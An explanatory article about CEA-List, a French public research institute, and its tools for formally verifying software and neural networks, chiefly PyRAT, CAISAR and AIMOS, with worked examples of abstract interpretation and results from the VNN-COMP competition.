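# CEA-List: the French institute for trustworthy AI and neural network verification

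## What is CEA-List, and why does it verify neural networks?

CEA-List is a French public research institute for digital systems, with about 1,000 staff at Paris-Saclay and in Grenoble. It researches everything from chips, sensors and robots to software and artificial intelligence. In AI safety it is best known for PyRAT and CAISAR, tools that check mathematically whether a neural network behaves as its designers require. This work grew out of an older speciality, verifying software on which lives depend.

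CEA-List is part of the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique et aux énergies alternatives (CEA), the French atomic energy commission. The provisional government founded the CEA in October 1945, and "alternative energies" was added to its name in 2010. The CEA now works well beyond nuclear physics and is France's second-largest public research body after the CNRS. It employed 21,763 people in 2023 on a budget of €6.1 billion, according to the *Rapport d'évaluation du CEA* (2025) by Hcéres, the national evaluator of research and higher education. Five of its nine centres belong to its military division.

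### An institute that lives on contracts

The CEA set up List in 2001 as the Laboratoire d'intégration des systèmes et des technologies. Its expertise grew out of the needs of the nuclear industry and later moved on to complex digital systems in general, according to AERES (2013), the agency that preceded Hcéres. List is one of the institutes of the CEA's technological research division, alongside Leti and Liten, whose task is to carry research into industry. AERES placed List's work between steps 3 and 6 of the nine-step scale that engineers use to rate a technology's maturity, or roughly from a first proof of concept to a prototype that works in realistic conditions. University laboratories usually stop before these steps, and companies hesitate to fund them.

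CEA-List's *Rapport scientifique 2025* lists about 1,000 people, an annual budget of €137 million, 200 industrial partners and some 500 projects a year. External resources make up 80% of the budget, so roughly €110 million a year has to come from company contracts, French and European grants and other outside money. That share is high even by the CEA's standards. In 2023, external money made up 42% of the budget for the CEA's civil research as a whole (€911 million of €2,168 million), according to Hcéres.

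List became this dependent on outside money early. AERES found that between 2008 and 2012, List's income from industrial contracts quadrupled while the CEA's subsidy stayed flat, falling from 40% to 25% of the institute's resources. Since 2006, List has also held the Carnot label, which the French state gives to public laboratories that do much of their research with companies. Carnot money helps pay for exploratory research that no client has commissioned.

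Evaluators have mostly approved of the arrangement. In Hcéres' *Résumé final de l'évaluation de l'unité* (2019), the committee called List's dealings with industry an exemplary success and its number of patents remarkable. It also worried that having so many projects could fragment the research, asked for doctoral theses to back the exploratory work, and wanted the institute to do more in standards bodies beyond Europe. Hcéres published a newer evaluation, *LIST*, on 24 April 2025. In CEA-List's *Rapport d'activité 2024*, the institute's director, Alexandre Bounouh, quoted the committee as finding List's position, early research in the service of industrial competitiveness, "unique au niveau national". Since a director will naturally quote the most favourable passages, the 2019 text is a better guide to evaluators' concerns. In its 2025 review of the whole CEA, Hcéres also recommended regular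 talks with Inria, the national computer science institute, to clarify how the two bodies complement each other.

### Proof for critical software

An institute with this kind of funding works on the problems that manufacturers bring to it. Makers of reactors, trains and aircraft, for example, need to convince a safety authority that a program will never do something dangerous. Tests alone may not be convincing, as the first Ariane 5 rocket showed. It broke up about 40 seconds after launch in 1996 because its guidance software tried to convert a large number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. The same code had worked on Ariane 4, whose trajectory kept the number small.

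A supplement to the aviation standard DO-178C lets manufacturers replace certain tests with proofs, which are stronger evidence, and the railway standard EN 50128 highly recommends formal methods for software at the two most demanding safety levels. Since 2021, CEA-List has helped the Compagnie des Signaux develop tools for designing computerised railway signal boxes. CEA-List reports that the tools and their code generator obtained official approval in 2025.

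Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or network meets a stated requirement for every input in a given set. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A proof can cover them all in seconds because it reasons about the inputs as a set instead of testing each one.

Frama-C is the institute's open-source platform for doing this with programs in C, the language of much embedded software. CEA-List and Inria released it in 2008. An earlier CEA tool, Caveat, had already allowed Airbus to replace some unit tests with proofs on software for the A380. An engineer who uses Frama-C begins by writing a specification, that is, a requirement precise enough for a tool to check. It takes the form of a contract in the comments above a function:

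```
/*@ requires x > INT_MIN;
    assigns \nothing;
    ensures \result >= 0; */
int magnitude(int x) { return x < 0 ? -x : x; }
```

The `requires` line states what the caller must guarantee, `ensures` states what the function promises in return, and `assigns \nothing` rules out side effects.

One of Frama-C's modules, WP, checks such a contract by working backwards from the promise. If x is negative, the function returns −x, so the promise holds if −x ≥ 0, which is true for any negative x. If x is zero or positive, the function returns x, and the promise holds again. WP can also check that computing −x never overflows. A 32-bit integer runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest value has no positive counterpart. The `requires` line excludes that value, and without it the proof fails. WP turns each of these steps into a logical formula and passes it to an automatic solver.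 CEA-List builds its own solver, Colibri, which won two categories for floating-point arithmetic at the international SMT-COMP competition in 2025.

Another module, Eva, requires much less work from the engineer. It checks for run-time errors, such as divisions by zero or reads outside an array, using abstract interpretation, which analyses a program on whole sets of values at once with approximations that leave out no possible behaviour. For example, if x lies between 0 and 10, then 2x + 1 lies between 1 and 21, so dividing by it is safe for every x in the range. Intervals are one example of an abstract domain, the kind of shape used to represent sets of values during the analysis.

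Approximation can cause false alarms. Suppose the program divides by x − x + 1, which always equals 1. An analysis that tracks only intervals does not account for the two x's being the same number, so it computes a range from −9 to 11. Because that range includes zero, the analysis warns of a division by zero that can never happen. The engineer then has to refine the analysis or dismiss the alarm by hand.

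Errors in the other direction would be far worse, and the platform is designed to exclude them. Soundness means that a tool never declares a property proved when it is false. If Eva raises no alarm on a division, no permitted input can make the divisor zero. This guarantee holds only if the compiler translates the code faithfully, the engineer has described any missing library code correctly, and the analyser has no relevant bug. A proof also shows only that the code meets its specification, which may be too weak. For example, a version of `magnitude` that always returned 0 would satisfy the contract above.

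### From C programs to neural networks

The simplest kind of neural network is a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, sums them, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the result. This function is usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU layer with weights W and biases b turns a vector x into max(0, Wx + b). For example, a unit with weights 2 and −3 and bias 1 turns the inputs (1, 0.5) into 1.5, and the inputs (0, 1) into 0 because the sum is −2.

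That program has no pointers or recursion, only multiplications, additions and a comparison with zero, so an engineer could export the network as C code and run Eva on it. But intervals lose track of how values depend on one another, as with x − x + 1, and over many layers of weighted sums the ranges can grow until they are useless. A more basic problem is that nobody can write a contract that states which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, and if anybody could, there would be little need for the network. Julien Girard-Satabin, an engineer at the institute who works on this problem, says in the *Rapport scientifique 2025* that a network is a succession of very large algebraic calculations with no apparent link to the result, and that Python, the language in which most developers build networks, is itself very hard to analyse.

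Adversarial examples gave researchers a requirement that they could write down. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a network gives a wrong answer; a photograph of a stop sign, say, with faint noise that makes the network report a speed limit. The corresponding requirement is local robustness, the property that a network's decision stays the same for every input within a set distance of a given one. If the network gives each class j a score fⱼ and chooses class c for the input x, then local robustness at x means that

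f_c(x′) > fⱼ(x′) for every other class j and every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε in each coordinate i.

A digit-reading network is locally robust at a particular image of a 7 if it still outputs 7 under any combination of pixel shifts of up to, say, 1% of the brightness range each. Stating this property doesn't require a definition of a 7. But the property covers only images close to the original, and a network that misreads the original as a 1 can still be locally robust if it outputs 1 for all of them.

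Exhaustive testing can't verify even this modest property. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels. If each can go up one brightness level, go down one or stay the same, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ variants, or about 10³⁷⁴. Random sampling can estimate how often the network fails on these variants, which is enough for some purposes. But an attacker can follow the network's gradients, which may make it easy to find a failure too rare for a million random trials to reveal.

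The usual measures of test quality help little with neural networks. In ordinary critical software, engineers track which lines and branches of code their tests execute. But a single image executes nearly every line of a network's code, because the program performs the same matrix multiplications whatever the image shows.

Abstract interpretation applies to neural networks with little change. Suppose the first input to the unit described above can be anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, and the second anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The output then lies between 1.0 and 2.0 for every combination. By computing such ranges through every layer, a tool obtains bounds on the final scores. If the lowest possible score of the right class is higher than the highest possible score of every other class, the tool has proved robustness. Soundness also keeps its meaning. A tool is unsound if it reports "robust"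 for an image when even one permitted alteration changes the label, however often it is right about other images. PyRAT addresses the problem of keeping the ranges tight enough to prove anything about a large network.

At CEA-List, this work developed in the same laboratory as the program analysis. The Software Safety and Security Laboratory designs automated analyses that detect vulnerabilities exhaustively and guarantee that software conforms to its specification. *Confidence-based safety properties in CAISAR H/F*, an advertisement for an internship starting in 2025, says the laboratory had "recently extended its activities" to trustworthy AI and created a new research group called AISER, for Artificial Intelligence Safety, Explainability and Robustness. The group's exact founding date is unclear, but CEA credits it with CAISAR, a platform for specifying and verifying AI systems that dates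 from 2022 at the latest. The advertisement also shows how close the two fields remain in practice. It asks for some knowledge of OCaml, the functional language Frama-C is written in, and lists both abstract interpretation and machine learning among the preferred skills.

### Fitting a network onto a chip

The institute's other main line of AI software adapts neural networks to small devices. A trained network may need more memory and power than a camera, drone or sensor has, and the chips in these devices differ widely. For years CEA-List's software for this was N2D2, which *A platform for responsible AI* describes as software for the "exploration, optimization, and generation of neural networks". Its successor is Aidge, an open-source platform at the Eclipse Foundation. In the English edition of its 2024 report, CEA-List called Aidge the first open-source software platform for embedded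 AI. That claim is hard to accept as worded, since Google's TensorFlow Lite and the Apache TVM compiler, both open-source, had offered comparable functions for years.

Much of Aidge's development now happens through DeepGreen, a project with more than 20 partners. The project aims to build what CEA-List calls a sovereign platform, which supports many kinds of chip so that a manufacturer can choose its hardware without depending on one supplier's software.

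Aidge reads a trained network, typically in the exchange format ONNX, and represents it as a graph of operations that it can rewrite. Some rewrites leave the result unchanged apart from rounding. For example, many networks rescale a layer's output in a separate step, and a tool can fold that step into the layer's weights to reduce the chip's work. Other rewrites alter the network itself. Quantisation replaces 32-bit floating-point weights with small integers, often of 8 bits, and a common scale factor. With a scale of 1/127, the weight 0.3 becomes the integer 38, which stands for about 0.299. With 8-bit weights, a network with a million weights shrinks from 4 megabytes to 1, and integer arithmetic uses less energy than floating-point arithmetic. Aidge then orders the operations, plans memory use, and generates code for the target chip.

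Quantisation also matters for verification, because thousands of small rounding errors can add up, and the network on the chip may then decide differently from the one its developers trained. A robustness proof for the original therefore does not automatically hold for the quantised copy. An engineer who wants a guarantee about the device has to verify the quantised version or bound the difference between the two networks. CEA-List has some reason to keep the two lines of work close, since DeepGreen is, by its own account, one of the two projects behind Girard-Satabin's research on how to specify what a network should do.

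## How does PyRAT prove that a network behaves as required?

PyRAT (Python Reachability Assessment Tool) computes a set that is certain to contain every output a network can give for a chosen set of inputs, then checks whether the whole set meets the requirement. It uses abstract interpretation, as Frama-C's Eva module does for C programs. CEA-List has been developing PyRAT since 2019. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024, revised September 2025), by Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, three of its developers, describes the tool. The code is closed, but a free academic licence exists for research and teaching.

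### From two files to an answer

A run starts with two files. One holds the trained network, usually in the ONNX format, and the other holds the property, usually in VNN-LIB, a format that many verification tools share. Take a tiny network with one input x and one output:

z = ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x)

It has two hidden units, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first. Suppose that x can be anything from −1 to 1, and that the designers require z to be at most 2.2. A VNN-LIB file describes a failure, so it asks for a permitted x that pushes z to 2.2 or more:

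```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 -1))
(assert (<= X_0 1))
(assert (>= Y_0 2.2))
```

If no such x exists, the property holds.

PyRAT first rewrites the network into a form that is easier to analyse but gives the same result for the property. For example, it turns the max-pooling layers in some image networks, which keep the largest of several values, into ReLUs and additions, since max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. If the property compares two outputs, as local robustness does, PyRAT adds a final layer that computes their difference.

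Next, PyRAT looks for a counterexample by running the network on random points and on inputs produced by adversarial attacks. A single counterexample disproves the property. If PyRAT finds none, it passes the whole input set through the network layer by layer and compares the resulting output set with the property.

PyRAT gives one of four answers. "True" means PyRAT has proved the property. "False" comes with a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. "Unknown" means the computed set was too loose to show whether the property holds, and "timeout" means PyRAT ran out of time.

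### Intervals, zonotopes and their refinements

How often PyRAT returns "unknown" depends largely on the abstract domain. The simplest domain is intervals. In the example, x + 2 lies between 1 and 3, and the first ReLU leaves it unchanged. The second ReLU turns the range of x into 0 to 1, so intervals bound the difference z between 1 − 1 = 0 and 3 − 0 = 3. The true range is only 1 to 2, because z equals x + 2 when x is negative and exactly 2 otherwise. The interval bounds are too wide because, as with x − x + 1, they ignore that both terms depend on the same x.

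A zonotope keeps track of the connection. It represents a set of values as a centre plus weighted noise terms, each between −1 and 1, and two variables that share a noise term move together. Here x is simply e₁, and x + 2 is 2 + e₁. Additions and multiplications by fixed weights are exact in this form. So is a ReLU whose input is always positive or always negative. The difficult case is an "unstable" ReLU, whose input runs from l below zero to u above it. Its graph has a kink at zero that a weighted sum cannot follow, so PyRAT uses an approximation:

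output = a·x + b + b·e, with a = u/(u − l) and b = −u·l/(2(u − l))

Here e is a new noise term. The formula describes a band between two parallel lines. The lower line passes through the origin and the upper one joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, so the graph stays inside the band for every x from l to u.

For the second unit, l = −1 and u = 1, which gives a = 0.5 and b = 0.25. ReLU(x) becomes 0.5e₁ + 0.25 + 0.25e₂, and therefore

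z = (2 + e₁) − (0.5e₁ + 0.25 + 0.25e₂) = 1.75 + 0.5e₁ − 0.25e₂

The noise terms can add or subtract at most 0.75, so z lies between 1 and 2.5. This proves that z is at least 1, which could not be proved with the intervals, but it doesn't prove that z is at most 2.2.

Zonotopes can also be less precise than intervals. This one gives ReLU(x) a lower limit of −0.5, while the interval gives the correct limit of 0, since a ReLU never outputs a negative number. By default, PyRAT therefore computes intervals alongside any other domain and keeps only the values that lie within both.

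Constrained zonotopes add inequalities that the noise terms must satisfy. For y = ReLU(x), PyRAT adds y ≥ x and y ≥ 0, which cut away the part of the band below the graph. In the example, z = 2 + x − y, so y ≥ x means that z cannot exceed 2, which proves the property.

A real network may have thousands of such inequalities, and at that scale exact solvers become slow and can make rounding errors. PyRAT instead gives each inequality a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and searches for the multipliers that give the tightest bound. In the example, the upper bound on z is the largest value of z + λ(y − x), which is 2.5 for λ = 0, 2.25 for λ = 0.5 and 2 for λ = 1. Every λ ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so PyRAT can stop the search at any point and still have a sound result.

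Hybrid zonotopes add noise terms that can only be −1 or 1. These terms switch between the two branches of a ReLU, which makes the representation exact. A solver then has to search through combinations of these values, which is difficult.

### Splitting the problem

Branch and bound splits a verification problem into smaller cases and bounds each one until it proves them all or finds a counterexample. In the example, PyRAT can split the inputs at x = 0. From −1 to 0, the second ReLU outputs 0, so z = x + 2 lies between 1 and 2. From 0 to 1, the second ReLU outputs x, so the two x's cancel and z is exactly 2. The two cases cover every permitted input, and z is between 1 and 2.2 in both. A good domain still helps after the split, because plain intervals give a range of 1 to 3 for the right half, which would have to be cut into five pieces to bring the upper bound down to 2.2.

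PyRAT can split the range of the network input that seems to influence the property most. It can also split on a ReLU, treating negative and positive inputs to the ReLU as separate cases. The two methods are equivalent in the example, but they perform very differently on larger networks.

Lemesle and colleagues compared input splitting and ReLU splitting on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks with only five inputs that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. One property requires that if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays at or below 1,500. Using constrained zonotopes, PyRAT settled 55 of 186 problems without splitting, 125 with ReLU splitting and 185 with input splitting. ReLU splitting did better on 100 small colour photographs from the CIFAR-100 dataset, each with 3,072 input values. PyRAT proved robustness for 8 images without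 splitting, the same 8 with input splitting and 32 with ReLU splitting.

If a network's only non-linear operations are ReLUs, splitting on them must eventually produce "true" or "false". This can take a very long time, since n unstable ReLUs can lead to 2ⁿ cases.

### Mooring lines on offshore platforms

Splitting was decisive in CEA-List's work with the engineering company Technip Energies on a network that detects failures in the mooring lines of offshore platforms. The network is a small classifier with 7 inputs, three hidden layers of 25 neurons and 5 outputs. The partners defined four safety properties, each covering a wide range of inputs, so between 60% and 100% of the ReLUs were unstable.

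PyRAT proved all four properties. A single pass with zonotopes took 0.13 seconds for all four but returned "unknown" each time. With input splitting, zonotopes proved them in 95 seconds, using about 14,000 analyses. Constrained zonotopes with ReLU splitting took as long but used only 2,300 analyses. Hybrid zonotopes took 6.3 seconds because the network is small enough for an exact solver. On ACAS Xu, hybrid zonotopes left 150 of the 186 problems undecided.

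These are stronger statements than local robustness, but Lemesle and colleagues do not specify the four properties, so readers cannot judge how much of the detector's job the properties cover. The proofs also apply only to the network, so they offer no protection against a faulty sensor.

### PyRAT at VNN-COMP

PyRAT has entered VNN-COMP, the annual international competition for neural network verification tools, every year since 2023. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets nothing if it answers "unknown" or times out. If tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. The problems are grouped into benchmarks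 of related problems. In each benchmark, the best tool receives a score of 100 and the others receive a proportional share. A tool's final score is the sum of its benchmark scores.

PyRAT came third in 2023, less than nine points behind second-placed Marabou (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023, *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*). It came second in 2024 (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*), then third in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and again in 2026. Alpha-beta-CROWN, from a team now led at the University of Illinois, won all four editions.

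| Year | PyRAT's place | PyRAT's score | Winner's score | PyRAT's share of the winner's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 3rd of 7 | 585.5 | 930.9 | 63% |
| 2024 | 2nd of 8 | 1,000.8 | 1,200.0 | 83% |
| 2025 | 3rd of 7 | 1,228.4 | 1,566.9 | 78% |
| 2026 | 3rd of 13 | 1,813.6 | 2,344.0 | 77% |

The scores are for the main track, and the benchmarks change from year to year, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

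PyRAT's second place in 2024 may have been partly due to another tool's formatting problem. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, scored 0 after losing points for correct answers in an unexpected format. It beat PyRAT the following year.

PyRAT trails the winner mainly because it cannot prove some true properties in time. In 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, and PyRAT solved 2,679. Proofs account for 396 of the 485-problem difference, and counterexamples for 89. Lemesle and colleagues found the same pattern in the 2024 results, where PyRAT had about 500 more timeouts than the winner, about 400 of them on properties that hold. They say PyRAT does particularly well on problems with few inputs but falls behind on image networks such as those for CIFAR-100, and they attribute the lag to weaknesses in how it splits on ReLUs.

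In 2026 PyRAT also lost to Vibecheck, a new verifier that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points. PyRAT took seven years to develop, but that no longer gives it much of an advantage on performance alone.

PyRAT is meant to support safety cases, where avoiding wrong answers matters more than a few extra proofs, and its record on wrong answers is better than its ranking. The organisers counted no wrong answers from PyRAT in the main tracks of 2023, 2024 and 2026, but 94 from NeuralSAT in 2026. Lemesle and colleagues also report that PyRAT was one of only two tools found correct on SoundnessBench, a collection of networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

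CEA-List has ties to the competition. It paid for the computing in 2024 and shared the cost with the software company MathWorks in 2025, and Girard-Satabin co-wrote the 2026 report. However, the organisers score the results automatically and publish the files, so outsiders can check them.

### Rounding errors

In 2025 the organisers found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another, because the two rounded differently, so it was not always clear which answers were wrong. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of results, one that accepted only exact violations and one that allowed a tolerance of one millionth. PyRAT came third in both, with no errors under the strict rule and two under the lenient one. In 2026 the organisers decided that a counterexample that depends on a tolerance could still earn points but would no longer count against a tool that had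 proved the property.

PyRAT accounts for its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the range always includes the exact result. It can do this only on an ordinary processor. A graphics processor (GPU) is much faster for large networks, but PyRAT cannot control the direction of rounding on one, so the guarantee does not cover rounding errors. The user chooses between rigour and speed. PyRAT competed on machines without a GPU until 2025 and on one with a GPU in 2026, so any proofs it computed on the GPU that year lack the full guarantee.

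Even a proof computed with careful rounding applies to the network in exact arithmetic, whereas the device that runs the network will round. If the limit on z is 2.2, the device's rounding errors hardly matter when the proof shows that z is at most 2, but they might matter when the proven bound is 2.1999999.

Floating-point rounding is less of a problem for networks that compute mostly with integers. In a project with Airbus, PyRAT verified versions of ACAS Xu that use 8-bit integers and accounted for rounding in the remaining floating-point operations. Airbus then designed a hybrid system that uses the networks only under conditions for which PyRAT has verified them.

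### The problem of scale

Finding the exact set of outputs of a ReLU network is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is fast in every case. Approximation makes each pass feasible, but a zonotope still takes more time and memory as its number of noise terms grows, and every unstable ReLU adds one. PyRAT can merge noise terms to save time and memory. The result remains sound, but the bounds become looser, so PyRAT is more likely to return "unknown".

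The CIFAR-100 experiment used a network with 2.5 million parameters, which is small by current standards. With a GPU and 100 seconds per image, PyRAT's best method proved robustness for 32 of the 100 images, found counterexamples for 12 and left 56 undecided. Lemesle and colleagues plan to improve on this by speeding up each analysis and choosing better ReLUs to split.

Developers have also trained networks to be easier to verify. In one project, they did this with image classifiers, using images of 224 by 224 pixels. The classifiers reached 95% accuracy, and PyRAT proved local robustness to small changes for more than 90% of the test images. That is a much better result on much larger images, but this approach requires control over the training, which a buyer of a finished network doesn't have.

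A network's number of parameters only partly determines how hard it is to verify. In 2024, PyRAT proved 10 of 18 properties of VGGNet-16, an image network with 138 million parameters. It solved none of the 200 problems about two vision transformers with only about 70,000 parameters each, although alpha-beta-CROWN solved dozens. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, multiply values that each depend on the input, and they use softmax, a function that turns scores into proportions. A zonotope can only approximate these operations, and splitting on ReLUs does not remove the error. PyRAT's developers have since worked on transformers, and the description of their 2026 entry lists transformers among the supported architectures.

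A language model with 70 billion parameters is about 500 times the size of VGGNet-16 and a million times the size of those vision transformers. VNN-COMP's closest benchmark to such models is safeNLP, which includes questions to medical chatbots. In it, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the tools verify only the classifier of about 4,000 parameters that sorts these lists into two classes.

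Even a much faster tool would need a property to check, and "never give dangerous medical advice" is at least as hard to specify as a pedestrian in a photograph. Lemesle and colleagues do not claim to verify large language models. They plan to work on recurrent networks and transformers, and on embedded systems with the team behind Aidge.

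## What can CAISAR and the institute's other tools check?

CAISAR (Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Safety and Robustness) is an open-source platform that lets an engineer write one specification and send it to several verification tools, including PyRAT. These tools, called provers, support different operations and are fast on different problems. Without a common platform, an engineer who wants to check a result with another prover has to learn how to use it and often adapt the files to it.

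The exchange format VNN-LIB solves only part of this problem. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a file can set bounds on a network's inputs and outputs and compare the outputs with one another, but cannot refer to a second network or do arithmetic on an input before the network receives it. VNN-LIB files are also long. Local robustness takes one line of mathematics, but stating it for a single small image took a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025).

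### From a requirement to an answer

For example, CAISAR can check the ACAS Xu property about a distant, much slower aircraft. The property limits the "clear of conflict" score to 1,500 when the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while one's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more.

The network works with rescaled numbers. Multiplying its output by about 373.95 and adding about 7.52 gives the score on the original scale. The limit of 1,500 appears in the usual VNN-LIB file as roughly 3.991, which means nothing to an aviation engineer, and a mistake in the conversion would be hard to spot. Researchers call this difference between the expert's requirement and the one a prover checks the embedding gap.

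In CAISAR, the engineer can keep the original units. Specifications are in WhyML, the language of Why3, an established platform for proving programs correct. Slightly simplified, this one reads:

```
let clear_score (i: input) : t
  requires { valid_input i /\ distant_and_slow i }
  ensures  { result .<= (1500.0:t) }
= let scores = nn @@ (normalize_input i) in
  denormalize_output (scores[clear_of_conflict])
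```

The `requires` and `ensures` lines work as they do in a Frama-C contract, and `nn @@` applies the network to an input. Separate definitions specify the two rescaling steps.

CAISAR first loads the network and converts it into a graph in which each node is an operation, such as an addition or a ReLU. It then moves the arithmetic from the specification into this graph, adding nodes before the first layer to rescale the five inputs and nodes after the last layer to convert the score back to its original scale. The resulting network is slightly larger and accepts distances in feet. The specification is now just a list of bounds, which VNN-LIB can express. CAISAR writes the network and the bounds to separate files, runs the provers the user has chosen and collects their answers.

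Alberti and colleagues count nine tools that CAISAR supports, among them PyRAT, alpha-beta-CROWN, nnenum and Marabou. The developers added alpha-beta-CROWN and nnenum in 2023 with version 0.2, according to the announcement *New release of CAISAR, a platform for characterizing AI safety and robustness*. The provers need no modification, because each receives what looks like an ordinary network.

The same technique can merge several networks into one graph. When one network feeds its output to another, an engineer can check whether the second still chooses the right class if the first network's input changes slightly. An engineer can also check whether the outputs of two networks stay within 0.125 of each other on every valid input, which is one way to compare a quantised copy with its original.

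Merging also lets a good abstract domain use the fact that both networks receive the same input. Suppose the original computes 0.3x, the 8-bit copy computes 0.2992x, and x lies between 0 and 1. Computing an interval for each network separately allows a difference of up to 0.3. A zonotope for the merged graph tracks the shared x and gives a maximum of 0.0008.

CAISAR can also translate support vector machines, an older type of classifier that compares an input with selected training examples. But it can't pass everything WhyML can express on to provers. The length of every vector must be known in advance, and CAISAR cannot directly handle requirements of the form "for every x there is a y". It also leaves out if-then conditions, since few provers accept them.

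### What the rewriting costs

To measure the effect of the extra nodes, Alberti and colleagues checked ten ACAS Xu properties twice, once in the usual rescaled form and once in original units. A correct translation should not change any answer. In the table below, Maraboupy is the Python version of Marabou.

| Prover | Usual form | Original units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nnenum | 10 right | 7 right, 3 crashes |
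| PyRAT | 6 right, 4 timeouts | 2 right, 8 timeouts |
| Marabou | 7 right, 2 timeouts, 1 crash | 10 failures (unsupported operation) |
| maraboupy | 7 right, 1 wrong, 2 timeouts | 4 wrong, 6 timeouts |

PyRAT never gave contradictory answers, but it lost four of its six answers to timeouts. Most time limits were about four minutes, and PyRAT has solved nearly all ACAS Xu problems in other tests, so the drop is due more to the rewriting than to the difficulty of the networks. CAISAR breaks vectors into single numbers to insert its nodes, whereas provers are fastest on large blocks of numbers.

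A second prover is useful because it can expose errors in the first. Maraboupy reported counterexamples to properties that hold. Alberti and colleagues noticed this because other provers had proved the same properties, and they reported the problem to Marabou's developers.

PyRAT, running through CAISAR, gave the same results as SAVer, a specialised tool, on all ten robustness problems for support vector machines. PyRAT took about 20 seconds per problem, while SAVer took about 45 milliseconds.

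The provers did worst on properties that involve two networks. For the chained networks, nnenum and PyRAT timed out after an hour. Maraboupy returned that the property was false, but its record on ACAS Xu makes this result hard to trust without checking the counterexample. For the comparison of two networks, every prover timed out. CAISAR thus makes it possible to state these properties, but the provers mostly cannot prove them yet. Alberti and colleagues hope that prover developers will now work on them.

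Companies have reportedly used CAISAR on cases that are not public. CEA-List's *AI robustness and safety characterization software* mentions weld inspection at Renault and users at the universities of Dortmund and Edinburgh.

### Requirements that nobody can write down

ACAS Xu is an unusually convenient example because its five inputs have physical meanings. A camera image has no variable for "pedestrian", and a better specification language would not add one. Without such variables, even a prover that works perfectly might have nothing important to prove, which is the most serious objection to formal verification of perception.

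Cordeiro and colleagues trace the difficulty to the set of inputs a network will receive in use. A specification for a vision system should cover only realistic images, not random coloured dots, but no mathematical definition of a realistic image exists. The usual substitute is local robustness around each image in a dataset. CAISAR makes this easy to write, since one line can apply a property to every image in a file. But an image of a pedestrian in an unfamiliar coat may be too different from every image in the file for these checks to cover it.

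CEA-List's first answer was to use a simulator. In driving simulators, a program draws each image from a description of the scene, so it is known whether the scene contains a pedestrian. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, proposed to build the specification on that description. For every scene s that contains a pedestrian, the requirement becomes

network(simulator(s)) = "pedestrian"

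A proof would cover every image the simulator could draw, not only the ones tested. It would depend entirely on how realistic the simulator is, and the prover would have to analyse the drawing program together with the network. CAISAR still uses part of this work to translate networks into logical formulas.

Another approach drops the dataset and states a requirement for all inputs. Confidence-based robustness requires that when the network is confident enough about an input, no small change to that input alters its decision. The decision may still change near the boundary between two classes, where confidence is low. Alberti and colleagues plan to add such properties to CAISAR. These properties do not require a definition of a realistic image but, like local robustness, can be satisfied by a network that is consistently wrong.

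In 2025, the institute also contributed to a paper on specification languages by Cordeiro and colleagues. Two of the eleven researchers who wrote it, Girard-Satabin and Augustin Lemesle, work at CEA, and the others come from seven other institutions. CEA-List presents this work in its scientific report, where it argues that existing benchmarks favour a very specific class of problems that seems remote from what industry needs. This matters when interpreting PyRAT's competition results, which come from such benchmarks.

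CEA-List's *Verification of neural networks* proposes two remedies. The more ambitious is a single language for the network, its training and its specification. The language's types could express facts such as "784 numbers between 0 and 1", so a compiler would reject many mistakes before any prover runs. The other remedy, which the paper calls more realistic, is to add formal descriptions to existing programs, much as Frama-C does for C.

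Cordeiro and colleagues compare CAISAR with Vehicle, another specification language. CAISAR connects to many more provers, while Vehicle can also train a network towards its specification and pass results on to a proof about the larger system. When they wrote, only Vehicle addressed the embedding gap. CAISAR has since narrowed this difference with the rewriting that Alberti and colleagues describe.

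Better specification languages help engineers who know what they want to verify but cannot express it to a prover. The simulator is still the institute's most direct answer to the pedestrian problem, but using it replaces the original question with a question about the simulator.

### AIMOS: testing without the right answer

AIMOS (AI Metamorphism Observing Software) tests how outputs change when inputs change, but does not provide proof. This method, called metamorphic testing, does not require knowing the correct output. For example, if a network advises a right turn when an intruding aircraft is 30 degrees to the left, it should advise a left turn when the intruder is 30 degrees to the right. A tester can check this symmetry without knowing whether turning is the best advice.

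CEA-List developed AIMOS within Confiance.ai, a French programme on trustworthy AI, and tried it on two cases from industry. For Airbus, it tested this symmetry on 45 ACAS Xu networks. According to CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?*, 42 were more than 95% stable, and the other three were 60% to 70% stable. For Renault, it ran several models on photographs of rear-axle welds with increasing blur and changes in exposure, then ranked the models by how stable their answers were. Renault planned to include AIMOS in its quality control.

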